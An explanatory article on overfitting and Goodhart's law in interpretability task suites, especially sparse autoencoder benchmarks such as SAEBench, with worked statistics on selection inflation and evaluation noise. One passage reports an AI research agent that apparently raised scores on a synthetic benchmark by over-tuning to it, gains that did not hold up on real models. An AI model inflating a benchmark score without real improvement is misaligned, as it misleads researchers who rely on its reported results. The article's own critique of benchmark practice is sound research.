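# Overfitting and Goodhart's law in fixed task suites for interpretability

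## What interpretability task suites measure and how a score can mislead

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a trained neural network between its input and its output. Researchers increasingly compare interpretability methods on task suites, which are fixed, published sets of tasks, data and scoring rules. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) released *SAEBench*, a suite for one family of methods. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) released *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, to compare methods of different kinds. They complained that researchers often compared new methods with older ones only in ad hoc evaluations, using metrics that might not apply elsewhere.

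A shared task suite lets researchers compare methods, but it also gives them a score to raise. Overfitting means fitting the quirks of a particular dataset instead of the underlying pattern. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the principle that a measure tends to become less useful as a measure once people make it a target. In either case, scores can rise without the methods getting better at explaining a network.

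### What an interpretability method claims to find

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and transforms them layer by layer. The numbers a layer produces for a given input are its activations. For the word "Paris", one layer might produce a list of two thousand numbers that contains the information that Paris is in France. An interpretability method claims to locate such information or to explain what the network does with it. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) judge success by whether knowing the mechanism allows someone to predict the network's behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach another practical goal such as controlling it.

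The simplest tool is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train on activations to detect a concept. A probe might learn to tell, from one layer's activations, whether a sentence is in French. Success shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Sharkey and colleagues warn that a probe can succeed on activations with no causal connection to the output.

A probe also requires someone to name the concept in advance. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) remove that requirement. Single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things, and a common hypothesis is that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons. An SAE is a second, smaller network that rewrites the activations as a sparse combination of many learned directions. Each learned unit is a latent, meant to stand for one concept: one latent might be active on mentions of the Eiffel Tower and zero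 elsewhere. In the basic design that Karvonen and colleagues describe, an encoder turns the activations x into latent values h, setting negative values to zero, and a decoder turns h back into an approximation x̂. Training minimises the loss

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original activations and the rebuilt ones. The right-hand term is a sparsity penalty, which adds up the sizes of the latents so that training drives most of them to zero. The constant λ sets how much accuracy to give up for sparsity. The usual measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of latents active at once. An SAE with 16,000 latents and an L0 of 50 uses about 50 of them to describe each piece of text.

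Researchers use ablation to find out whether a component matters to the network. They set chosen components or latents to zero, or to a replacement value, and see what changes. In an example from Sharkey and colleagues, a researcher copies activations from a run on "the capital of Italy is" into a run on "the capital of France is". If the answer changes from Paris to Rome, the copied activations carried the information that differs between the prompts. The test doesn't detect information the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city.

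A circuit is a set of components, and the connections between them, that together perform a task. A much-studied case is the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", where the circuit consists of the parts of the network that together produce "Mary". Mueller and colleagues score a circuit C inside a network N by its faithfulness:

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m measures how strongly the model prefers the right answer to a specific wrong one, and ∅ is the network with every component ablated. A value of 1 means the circuit alone reproduces the full network's preference, and 0 means it recovers none of that preference.

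### Why there is usually no answer key

Nobody has labelled the concepts inside a language model, so explanations of them cannot be scored against known answers the way an image classifier's outputs can. Developers design the training process but do not specify the internal mechanisms it produces. Sharkey and colleagues point out that researchers can find plausible explanations even for arbitrarily chosen directions in activation space, so a convincing explanation is not a safe substitute for labels. One method also cannot reliably check another. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) assessed four families of method, including SAEs and probes, on falsifiability, reproducibility and predictability, and found that none met all three standards.

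In some cases, researchers know the correct answer because they built the system to have one. They can compile a simple program into the weights of a small network, generate artificial activations from a known list of features, or train a model to have a planted behaviour.

For ordinary models, SAE researchers long relied on two measures they could compute without labels, reconstruction error at a given L0 and loss recovered. Loss recovered measures how well the model still predicts the next word when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activations. A score of 0 corresponds to wiping the activations out, and 1 to leaving them untouched. These measures are informative. When researchers inserted an SAE with 16 million latents into GPT-4 in 2024, the model's predictions fell to the level of one trained with a tenth of the computing power, which showed that the SAE was missing a good deal.

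An SAE can reconstruct activations well without being interpretable. Karvonen and colleagues note that an infinitely wide SAE with an L0 of 1 could in theory reconstruct everything perfectly and explain nothing, since it would amount to a lookup table with one latent per input. Feature absorption is a more realistic failure. Every pig is a mammal, so an SAE trained to be sparse can use one fewer active latent by learning "pig" and "mammal except pig" instead of "pig" and "mammal". Because of absorption, a latent that seems to mean "starts with S" may respond to 95 per cent of such words and miss the rest for no visible reason.

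The field therefore turned to downstream tasks, which test whether latents are useful, for example whether a classifier can detect a concept from one latent or whether ablating a handful of latents removes a bias. Such tasks are closer to what users of these tools want, but they are still proxy metrics, measurable scores that stand in for the property of interest. Chanin (2026) explains in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* that proxies are needed because the "true features" of a language model are unknown, so nobody can check directly how well an SAE has learned them.

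### Goodhart's law

Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The more familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on audit in British universities.

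In machine learning, the pressure comes from how researchers justify new work. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes an "iron rule" under which a new algorithm is accepted largely because it beats the best earlier result on a relevant benchmark. Chanin describes the same pattern in SAE research, where someone changes a penalty or an activation function and shows a small gain on the proxies, and later work builds on the version that scored best. These gains add up to progress when the proxies rank SAEs correctly. Otherwise, researchers put effort into changes that only look better and overlook real improvements.

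None of this requires bad faith. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, the most basic of which they call regressional. Let G be the true goal and M the measure, with

M = G + noise

Selecting for a high score M selects for both high true quality G and lucky noise, so the winner's true quality will tend to fall short of its score. The shortfall grows with the noise in the measure. If true quality and noise both follow bell curves of equal width, then on average half of a method's measured lead over the field is luck. In the extremal mechanism, optimisation pushes a measure into a region where its old relation to the goal no longer holds. The infinitely wide SAE is a fair illustration. In the causal mechanism, an intervention changes the relation itself, as when a teacher drills pupils in test-taking and marks come to depend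 less on knowledge. In the adversarial mechanism, another party with different aims exploits the measure.

### Training, validation and test data

Researchers guard against overfitting, as standard practice, by splitting their data. They fit a model on a training set, use a validation set to choose between versions and settings, and keep a test set to estimate how well the final choice will do on new examples. Interpretability suites can do the same. In the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, users discover circuits on the training split and tune their methods on the validation split before any test.

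Ordinary overfitting happens on the training set. A probe trained on only a hundred sentences, with two thousand activation values for each, can almost certainly use coincidences in the data to separate French from English perfectly. Its accuracy then falls on new sentences, which reveals the overfitting. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues explain in *Guilt Free Data Reuse* that accuracy on held-out data is a valid estimate of a model's true accuracy because the model is independent of that data.

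That independence lasts only until someone acts on the result. Suppose a team changes a setting, checks the test score again and keeps the change if the score went up. No one has trained on the test examples, but information about them has leaked into the method through the team's choices. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues call this adaptive overfitting in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, and define it as overfitting caused by test-set reuse. It is harder to notice than ordinary overfitting, which shows up in a probe as a gap between training and test accuracy. Adaptive overfitting inflates the test accuracy itself, so only fresh data can reveal it. When a whole field shares a suite, the choices may also be spread over many teams, each starting from the variant that did best in someone else's paper.

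### Five explanations for one gain

In an invented example, a suite covers eight concepts, and one of its tasks is to tell positive from negative film reviews using a single SAE latent. On a test set of 500 reviews, an established SAE scores 81 per cent and a new design scores 84 per cent, so the new design's inventors report a gain of three points.

The inventors may have fitted the sampling noise of the test set. With 500 reviews, chance typically moves a score of 81 per cent by about 1.8 points either way. If they tried twelve variants, all truly no better than the old SAE, the best score would be nearly three points too high on average. This assumes that the variants err independently, but real variants share many mistakes, which shrinks the effect. The error in a single comparison fixed in advance is as likely to be downward as upward, but picking the best of twelve favours upward errors.

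Alternatively, the gain may be real but confined to a narrow population of tasks. The new SAE might do better on film reviews, including unseen ones, but no better on complaints to a bank. Conclusions can also depend heavily on the choice of text. In an older experiment, human annotators gave very different meanings to the same directions inside BERT, a language model from 2018, depending on which dataset the examples came from. Mueller and colleagues warned that repeated work on the same tasks can lead to "hill-climbing on narrow distributions", so they added tasks that interpretability researchers had not already studied heavily.

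Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, separate these two explanations formally. Let S be the old test set, drawn from a population D, and S′ a new one drawn from a population D′. Writing L for the error rate, they split the difference between the two results into three parts:

L(S) − L(S′) = [L(S) − L(D)] + [L(D) − L(D′)] + [L(D′) − L(S′)]

The first bracket is the adaptivity gap, the error introduced by fitting a method to one particular test set. The middle bracket is the distribution gap between the populations, and the last is the sampling error of the new test. A drop in score on new data therefore does not prove adaptive overfitting, because the new data may be of a different or harder kind.

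That equation doesn't capture some misleading gains, because the metric may not track the property it is meant to measure. Accuracy from one latent shows that the latent correlates with positive reviews, but the inventors may want to claim that the model relies on it to judge reviews. The new latent could correlate better and still play no part in the model's judgement. Testing on more reviews, or more kinds of text, would only confirm the correlation. Chanin observes that a metric can be repeatable and good at telling SAEs apart while measuring the wrong thing.

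The baseline, the simpler or older method that a new one must beat to show progress, may also have been too weak. If the inventors tuned their own SAE carefully but ran the established one on default settings, equal tuning might bring both to 84 per cent.

Or the inventors may have reported only the favourable result, a three-point gain on film reviews, when the new SAE lost a little on most of the other seven concepts. Dwork and colleagues describe this error more generally: when an analyst runs many analyses and publishes the best, the reported confidence is no longer accurate. In interpretability, the selection can happen before any experiment, when researchers choose the task. Sharkey and colleagues observe that circuit researchers have deliberately picked tasks that are simple to define and study, and that evaluation on tasks that weren't cherry-picked is still relatively uncommon.

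The published number is the same in all five cases, so telling them apart requires a further experiment, which is different for each explanation.

| Explanation of the three-point gain | Check that would expose it |
|---|---|
| Fitting the test set's sampling noise | Score the chosen variant on fresh film reviews from the same source |
| Fitting a narrow population | Score both SAEs on other kinds of text |
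| A metric that does not track the property | Ablate the latent and see whether the model's own judgement of reviews changes |
| A weak baseline | Tune the established SAE with equal effort |
| Favourable reporting | Publish the results for all eight concepts |

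## Tuning sparse autoencoders against SAEBench

SAEBench tests a trained SAE and reports eight scores. Karvonen and colleagues released a trial version in December 2024 and a revised one in March 2025, and Chanin describes the suite as the de facto standard for evaluating SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues left out an overall score, arguing that it would need arbitrary weights and could hide trade-offs, so a developer has eight separate scores to raise.

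### The eight metrics

Loss recovered, the older measure of how well the model predicts text from the SAE's reconstruction, compares three prediction errors:

loss recovered = (H* − H₀) / (H_orig − H₀)

H_orig is the unmodified model's error at predicting the next word, H* is its error when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activations, and H₀ is its error when zeros replace them. If these were 2.5, 2.7 and 12, the SAE would score 0.98.

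Automated interpretability tests whether a short description can capture what a latent responds to. GPT-4o mini reads excerpts that activate the latent and writes a description. A judge model then gets the description and 14 excerpts, and predicts which excerpts activate the latent. The score is the share of correct predictions across 1,000 latents. Ten of the 14 excerpts are random text, so if none of those activate the latent, a judge that always answered "no" would be right about 71 per cent of the time.

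In k-sparse probing, the software picks the k latents whose average activity differs most between texts with and without a concept, then trains a probe on those latents alone. A high score at k = 1 means a single latent is nearly enough to detect the concept.

RAVEL tests whether an SAE keeps separate facts in separate latents. The software copies chosen latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan while still answering that Parisians speak French. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

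The feature absorption metric looks for gaps such as a "starts with S" latent that misses some S-words. For each word, it compares how much of the "starts with S" signal comes from the main latents and how much from other latents that have taken it over:

absorption = other latents / (other latents + main latents)

If the main latents contribute three units of the signal and the other latents contribute one, absorption is 0.25. The published score is one minus the average absorption, so higher is better.

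For the unlearning metric, the software finds latents that are often active on texts about dangerous biology but rarely on Wikipedia articles, then sets them to negative values whenever they activate. With a good SAE, the model then fails questions on dangerous biology but still answers questions on subjects such as geography.

Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) starts from a deliberately biased classifier. In one task, every professor in the training data is male and every nurse is female, so the classifier learns gender along with profession. The software ablates the latents most strongly tied to gender and tests the classifier on balanced data:

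SCR = (A_abl − A_base) / (A_oracle − A_base)

A_base is the biased classifier's accuracy before ablation, A_abl is its accuracy after ablation, and A_oracle is the accuracy of a probe trained directly on the wanted concept. If these were 62, 74 and 92 per cent, ablation would have recovered 12 of the 30 missing percentage points, and the SAE would score 0.4.

Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) uses one probe for each of several classes, such as dentist and architect. The software ablates the latents most relevant to one class and compares the damage:

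TPP = accuracy lost by the targeted probe − average accuracy lost by the other probes

If ablating the "dentist" latents lowers the dentist probe's accuracy by 20 points and each other probe's accuracy by 2 points, that class contributes 0.18 to the average.

| Metric | Data behind it |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | 3,200 sequences of web text |
| Automated interpretability | 2 million tokens (word fragments) from the Pile, a large text collection |
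| k-sparse probing | 5 datasets, 35 yes-or-no tasks |
| RAVEL | 1 dataset, with 6 attributes of cities and Nobel laureates |
| Feature absorption | The model's own vocabulary |
| Unlearning | 1 set of biology questions and 4 unrelated exam subjects |
| SCR | 2 datasets, 8 pairs of classes |
| TPP | 2 datasets, 10 classes |

SCR and TPP use the same two datasets, Amazon product reviews and the professional biographies in Bias in Bios. K-sparse probing also draws tasks from both datasets. Three of the eight scores therefore overlap in their data, and an SAE that happens to suit these texts could do well on all three. The suite later added a broader version of sparse probing, with 113 datasets by Chanin's count.

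### What the first comparison found

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs to try out the suite. They combined seven architectures with three widths (about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents) and six target values of L0, from 20 to 640. They trained the SAEs on one layer of Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters, and one layer of the much smaller Pythia-160M. Every SAE trained on the same 500 million tokens in the same order, so differences in training data could not explain the results.

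One architecture stood out. A Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, consists of SAEs inside SAEs: the first few latents must reconstruct the activations on their own, then a larger group that includes them, and so on up to the full set. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds up the loss at every level. Leaving out an auxiliary term that keeps latents from falling silent, the loss is

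L = Σₘ (‖x − x̂ₘ‖² + λSₘ)

where x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents and Sₘ is their sparsity penalty. The small inner levels can only do well by learning general concepts. If the "mammal" latent skipped pigs, the inner level would reconstruct texts about pigs badly, so the design discourages feature absorption.

At the 65,000-latent width on Gemma-2-2B, the Matryoshka SAEs scored best on five of the eight metrics: absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP. The lead held mainly for L0 between 40 and 200, and Karvonen and colleagues put it at 30 to 40 per cent on SCR and absorption. The lead also grew with width, while most other designs got worse at separating concepts as they got wider. But Matryoshka SAEs did worse than the simpler TopK and BatchTopK designs on the older test, reconstruction at a given L0. A developer who looked only at reconstruction would have rejected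 the design that did best on most of the other tests.

The SCR advantage did not appear on Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a small model represents concepts such as professions too weakly for the test to work, and they based their main conclusions on Gemma-2-2B. Their explanation is plausible, but with only two models tested, the advantage could equally well depend on the model. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a separate benchmark, gives the Matryoshka design some support. It scored SAEs on artificial activations built from known features, with five training runs at each L0. Matryoshka SAEs again recovered the features best but reconstructed the activations poorly.

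Another early finding, from the December 2024 version, was that ReLU SAEs, the oldest of the seven designs, showed less absorption than newer ones. After Karvonen and colleagues improved the training recipe, ReLU SAEs showed the most. They believe the earlier SAEs had looked good because many of their latents were dead, meaning that they never activated. Anyone choosing an SAE by absorption alone would have favoured these defective ones.

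### How the suite becomes a target

Karvonen and colleagues offer SAEBench for measuring progress, choosing an SAE for a task, and "tuning training hyperparameters", the settings a developer fixes before training. The data, code and scored SAEs are public. A full evaluation takes one to two hours per SAE, and developers can repeat it as often as they like.

The suite separates training examples from test examples. In sparse probing, each probe is trained on 4,000 texts and scored on 1,000 others, and RAVEL uses 7,000 examples for training and 3,000 for testing. The SAE is trained on unlabelled text. These splits guard against ordinary overfitting by the probes, but not against adaptive overfitting by a developer who compares twenty SAEs on the same 1,000 test texts. Guarding against that would require a held-out set of tasks, such as professions or whole datasets that developers score only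 at the end. Neither the SAEBench paper nor its release page describes one.

A team that searches the founding study's grid of six L0 values, three widths and seven architectures ends up with 126 SAEs for one layer of one model. The team must also decide how many latents to ablate for SCR. SAEBench computes SCR for six choices (5, 10, 20, 50, 100 and 500), so the team has 756 SCR scores, all from the same eight pairs of classes. If it publishes the highest, it is reporting the best of 756 attempts at one small test, even though no label has leaked into training.

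Those attempts are far from independent, because the 10 most relevant latents are also among the top 20, and SAEs with similar L0 tend to behave alike. Karvonen and colleagues found that the differences between architectures stayed consistent for ablation sizes from 5 to 50, but not at 500. Some of the improvement would be real, since a badly chosen L0 makes an SAE worse, but the winning score does not show how much. Chanin concludes that the suite does not yet distinguish SAEs well enough to guide most decisions about their settings.

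The SAEBench paper avoided much of this problem by fixing its main ablation size at 20 and plotting results across the whole range of L0. It recommends that anyone proposing a new SAE train it at several sparsities, alongside directly comparable baselines. But for the unlearning metric, the software tries 16 combinations of settings on each SAE, discards those that lower accuracy on unrelated subjects below 99 per cent, and reports the lowest remaining accuracy on the biology questions. Every SAE gets the same search, but an SAE whose results vary a lot between settings gains more from having its best one chosen.

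### Papers that tuned on SAEBench or claimed gains on it

The clearest documented case of tuning on the suite comes from Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*. They studied a weakness of narrow SAEs. An SAE with too few latents for all the concepts in the activations can lower its reconstruction error by mixing correlated concepts into one latent. The inner levels of a Matryoshka SAE are narrow, so they suffer from this mixing, which the paper calls hedging. Absorption distorts latents in the opposite direction, and the remedy was to balance the two by giving each level its own weight in the loss:

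L = Σₘ βₘ (‖x − x̂ₘ‖² + λSₘ)

Chanin and colleagues gave the outermost of five levels a weight of 1 and multiplied the weight by a constant at each step inwards. With a multiplier of 0.75, the weights are 1, 0.75, 0.56, 0.42 and 0.32. A multiplier of 1 gives a standard Matryoshka SAE, and 0 gives an ordinary SAE. They trained ten SAEs from different random seeds at each setting and scored them on SAEBench. A multiplier of about 0.75 did better than either extreme on TPP, sparse probing and a measure of feature splitting, and it still scored well on absorption. Higher multipliers scored better on SCR, which the researchers call strange because SCR and TPP should measure the same thing.

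The ten seeds make it unlikely that one lucky training run produced the result. A toy model with known features also gave a reason to expect the best value to lie between the extremes, because the two distortions had cancelled out there. But the best value in the toy model was 0.25. The value of 0.75 came from the sweep, and Chanin and colleagues used the same scores to choose it and to show that it was better. The only data they added was a probing task on parts of speech, which they included in the sweep instead of keeping for a final check. This is tuning on the suite, but it isn't evidence of overfitting. Testing for overfitting would require scoring the multipliers on tasks that played no part in the choice, and 0.75 might well do best on those too.

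Other papers use SAEBench to argue that their method is better, and they differ in what they kept separate from tuning. In *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) combined eight SAEs into one and compared the result with a single SAE of the same total size. In their main experiments, they chose the component SAEs' settings by aiming to reconstruct 90 per cent of the variation in the activations, and did not use any SAEBench score. They also kept the usual ablation size of 20 for SCR. These choices left less room for tuning on the tasks.

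The gains were small, though, and depended on which of two methods was used to combine the SAEs. On the professor and nurse task, boosting, in which each new SAE learns what the earlier ones missed, raised SCR from 0.047 to 0.066, but the 95 per cent intervals overlap. Naive bagging, which averages SAEs trained from different starting points, lowered SCR to 0.021. In concept detection with a single latent, bagging did better on some datasets and boosting on others, so the claim that ensembling does better on every detection task relies on picking the better method for each one.

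*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (October 2026) chose its target L0 in a pilot run with one random seed, then reported scores averaged over five other seeds on the 113-dataset version of sparse probing and on RAVEL. A lucky pilot run therefore cannot inflate the published averages. Changing the seed produces a new SAE but leaves the tasks the same, so this precaution does not guard against choosing a setting that merely suits the public datasets.

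*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) claims that a new variant matches or improves on several SAEBench metrics, particularly absorption and RAVEL. It also reports that automated interpretability drops sharply at the lowest L0 values. The main comparison favoured the variant by not counting a core group of its latents towards the sparsity limit, but a second comparison that counted them found similar overall trends. These experiments used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, as did the founding study, the *Feature Hedging* sweep and the October 2026 paper, so even a real improvement could be specific to that layer.

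An automated search can quickly raise scores on a fixed benchmark. *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs* describes a March 2026 experiment in which an AI agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 repeatedly changed an SAE's design, trained it and checked its score. The agent used the artificial data of SynthSAEBench, where training takes about 20 minutes. Overnight, it raised the F1 score, which measures how accurately latents detect the known features, from 0.88 to 0.95. Within another day it had reached 0.97, matching a supervised probe.

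The author then tried to confirm the gains with SAEBench on a real language model, but the results were inconclusive. This is one of the few cases where somebody chose a design on one suite and checked it on another. One of the agent's main ideas seemed to fail on language models at its original setting, and at gentler settings the author could not tell an effect from noise. For example, TPP might rise while SCR fell. Evaluating a single change properly could cost more than $1,000, because it takes several seeds and several values of L0. A single SAEBench run costs much less, which gives developers a reason to settle for one.

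The author suspects that the agent "hill-climbed a bit too much" on one artificial model, and planned to build a set of varied ones. In the comments, a researcher who had automated similar work urged using a held-out evaluation set, and the author agreed that some of the gains were probably noise. This suspicion of overfitting is informed, but it isn't a measurement. A method could also fail on a language model because real activations differ from artificial ones, even if it had not overfitted the benchmark.

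### CE-Bench, a benchmark fitted to a benchmark

SAEBench scores have also guided the design of another benchmark. Gulko, Peng and Kumar (2025), in *CE-Bench*, wanted a cheaper measure of interpretability that needs no language model as a judge. They generated 5,000 pairs of short stories, each pair about one subject described in opposite ways, such as a powerful computer and a useless one. Their contrast score C is high when some latent responds very differently to the two stories. Their independence score I is high when some latent responds to the subject very differently from its average over all the stories. The final score subtracts a penalty for S, their measure of how many latents are active:

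score = C + I − αS

To set the weight α, they searched for the value that best reproduced SAEBench's interpretability scores on 48 public SAEs. They counted how often the two benchmarks ranked a pair of SAEs in the same order.

| Weight α | Pairs in the same order | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.12% | 0.55 |
| 1 | 75.53% | 0.68 |
| 0.25 | 77.30% | 0.71 |

The paper's headline rank correlation with SAEBench, above 0.7, was measured on the same 48 SAEs used to set the weight α. Gulko and colleagues also used these SAEs to compare three ways of summarising the latents, and adopted the one that agreed best with SAEBench. They could not check the agreement on a separate group of 45 SAEs because those had no public SAEBench scores. A fair test would have set α on some of the 48 and measured agreement on the rest.

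The resulting inflation is probably modest. One weight gives little freedom to fit 48 SAEs, and most of the improvement came from including sparsity at all rather than from adjusting its weight. The more serious problem is that agreement with SAEBench may not show that CE-Bench measures interpretability. Gulko and colleagues treat the SAEBench scores as ground truth, but those scores are based on a language model's guesses about when latents activate. If that procedure gives sparse SAEs higher scores for reasons unrelated to interpretability, tuning α will build the same bias into CE-Bench. The two benchmarks would then agree more closely without either becoming a better measure. Gulko and colleagues recommend CE-Bench as a lightweight filter during SAE development, with several metrics for the final evaluation. Used that way, it would let developers select for whatever SAEBench rewards before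 they had run SAEBench.

### Whether a higher score means a more useful SAE

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested whether the automated interpretability score predicts success at steering, which means adding a latent's direction to a model's activations to push its output towards a concept such as cake. They trained 90 SAEs across three language models, five architectures and six levels of sparsity. They took the interpretability score from SAEBench and the steering score from AxBench, a separate benchmark in which a language model rates whether the output shows the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently. For each concept, they chose the steering strength on five instructions and scored it on five held-out ones.

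They compared the two rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when every pair of SAEs comes in the same order on both scores and 0 when as many pairs agree as disagree. τ was 0.298, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.16 to 0.42. This means the SAE with the higher interpretability score was also better at steering in roughly 65 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The correlation was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, with a τ of 0.54 at an L0 of about 50, and there was no clear correlation at an L0 of 320 or more.

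Not every latent is useful for steering, so Wang and colleagues then selected latents that strongly changed the model's confidence in its next word. This raised steering scores by about 53 per cent over the best earlier selection method, and the association between steering and interpretability disappeared. Nobody had tuned these SAEs to raise their interpretability scores, so overfitting cannot explain the weak association. Knowing when a latent activates is different from being able to use it to change a model's output, so a developer who makes latents easier to describe has only a weak reason to expect better steering.

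## Picking winners from noisy or invalid scores

A developer who trains ten SAEs and publishes the one with the highest SAEBench score will usually have an improvement to report, even if all ten are equally good. In May 2026, Chanin released an audit that measured the random error in SAEBench's scores and found that two of the scores can fail to track an SAE's quality even after that error averages out.

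### The best of several equal variants

Suppose n variants all have the same true quality q, and each measured score differs from q by a random error that follows a bell curve with standard deviation s, the typical size of an error. The score of variant i is then

Xᵢ = q + sZᵢ

where Zᵢ is the error in units of s. The largest of the n errors stays below a value z only if every one of them does. This has probability Φ(z)ⁿ, where Φ(z) is the probability that a single error stays below z. For z = 1.5, Φ(z) is 0.933, and 0.933 to the power of ten is 0.50. So about half the time, the best of ten equal variants will look better than it is by more than 1.5s. With 30 variants, the halfway point rises to 2s.

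The average inflation comes from the same probability. Differentiating Φ(z)ⁿ gives the distribution of the largest error, and averaging z over that distribution gives

E[highest score] − q = s × ∫ z · nφ(z)Φ(z)ⁿ⁻¹ dz

where φ is the bell curve. The integral is about 1.54 for ten variants and 2.04 for 30.

SCR with 500 ablated latents is one of the noisier SAEBench scores. Chanin evaluated one SAE on it five times and got a mean score of 0.351, with a sample standard deviation of 0.022.

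| Equal variants tried | Expected inflation | Inflation at s = 0.022 | As a share of 0.351 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56s | 0.012 | 4% |
| 10 | 1.54s | 0.034 | 10% |
| 30 | 2.04s | 0.045 | 13% |
| 100 | 2.51s | 0.055 | 16% |

A team could therefore try ten settings and report a 10 per cent gain without having made any progress. The inflation in the best score grows slowly after the first few attempts, so even a small search produces most of it.

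The calculation assumes that the errors are independent. If the variants share a fraction ρ of their error variance, perhaps because an easy sample of test texts raises every score, the inflation is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With half the variance shared, the best of ten scores would be inflated by 0.024 instead of 0.034.

### Noise that re-evaluation misses

The figure of 0.022 is reseed noise, the spread in a score when the same SAE goes through the evaluation again with another random seed. A new seed changes such things as which texts the software samples and how its probes train. It doesn't change the SAE. But a developer who compares designs has to train a new SAE for each one, and training is random too. If the two kinds of error are independent, their variances add:

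s²(total) = s²(evaluation) + s²(training)

If training noise were 0.030, an invented figure, the total noise for SCR would be 0.037, and the expected inflation for the best of ten would rise from 0.034 to 0.057.

Training noise can be large even when an SAE seems to have finished learning. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* compared SAEs trained from different seeds. With limited training, reconstruction error could level off while the match between two SAEs' learned directions was still within 1.5 per cent of the random baseline. Longer training brought the directions closer together. In one of Chanin's experiments, the training seed accounted for 68 per cent of the variation in SCR with 20 ablated latents, and the SAE's design for 15 per cent.

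Neither kind of seed changes the underlying datasets. SCR uses two datasets, so an SAE that happens to suit them will keep its advantage no matter how many times a team retrains and re-evaluates it.

SAEBench can also hide the noise in its scores. Karvonen and colleagues required every metric to be deterministic, so repeating an evaluation with the same settings gives the same number. This helps others check a result, but fixing the seed makes its error repeatable without removing it. A developer who never changes the seed may mistake a quirk of that seed for a better design.

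### Five evaluations of one SAE

For the main measurement of reseed noise, Chanin used an SAE with about 65,000 latents for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, taken from Google DeepMind's public Gemma Scope collection. Chanin ran each evaluation five times with different seeds and recomputed the activations each time.

The audit turns s into a minimum reliable difference, the smallest gap between two single scores that would count as evidence at the usual 95 per cent level. The difference between two noisy scores has a standard deviation of s√2. If s were known exactly, the threshold would be 1.96 × √2, or 2.77 times s. Five runs give only a rough estimate of s, so Chanin replaced 1.96 with 2.78, the corresponding value from the t distribution:

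minimum reliable difference = 2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s

| Metric | Average score | s | Minimum reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 113 datasets, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Sparse probing, original version, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| RAVEL, combined score | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 latents ablated | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
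| SCR, 500 latents ablated | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 latents ablated | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |
| TPP, 500 latents ablated | 0.345 | 0.010 | 0.039 |

On TPP with 50 ablated latents, a rival SAE would have to score almost twice as high for a single comparison to mean much. RAVEL's combined score is far steadier, with an s of only 0.001, but the two rates it averages are not. The rate of intended changes and the rate of undisturbed facts each had an s of nearly 0.02. Runs that changed more of the intended facts presumably also disturbed more of the others, so the errors cancelled in the average.

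These thresholds don't apply directly to other SAEs. For SCR with 500 ablated latents, s was 0.007 on an SAE for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.060 on one for GPT-2 small. With s at 0.060, the best of ten equally good variants would gain 0.092 by luck, compared with an average score of 0.222.

They also don't account for testing many variants. Each comparison at the 95 per cent level has a 2.5 per cent chance of a false win for the new design, so a team that compares ten variants with an equally good baseline has up to a 22 per cent chance of at least one false win. Averaging over several seeds lowers the threshold. Chanin's formula gives about 2.3s with three evaluations of each SAE and 1.5s with five, but the appendix of the same audit lists lower values of 1.6s and 1.0s.

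One published score has the same problem. In the public SAEBench results, a smaller Gemma Scope SAE scores 0.344 on SCR with 500 ablated latents, but Chanin's five runs on that SAE averaged 0.302. The other scores in that comparison agreed to within 0.012, so the audit probably reproduced the evaluation correctly, and seed noise is enough to explain the gap.

### Telling similar SAEs apart

Low reseed noise is of little use if the SAEs being compared differ by even less. To test this, Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design that differed only in how many inner groups the training sampled at each step, from one to four. SAE developers usually compare small design changes like this one. Each variant had three training runs from different seeds, and the audit scored every run at nine points after an initial warm-up.

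For each of 34 scores, the audit split the variation into three parts and calculated how much came from the design:

share = V(variant) / [V(variant) + V(seed) + V(snapshot)]

V(variant) is the variance between the four variants' average scores, V(seed) is the variance between training runs of the same variant, and V(snapshot) is the variance between points within a run. In 5,000 simulations of pure noise, the share exceeded 0.20 less than once in a thousand.

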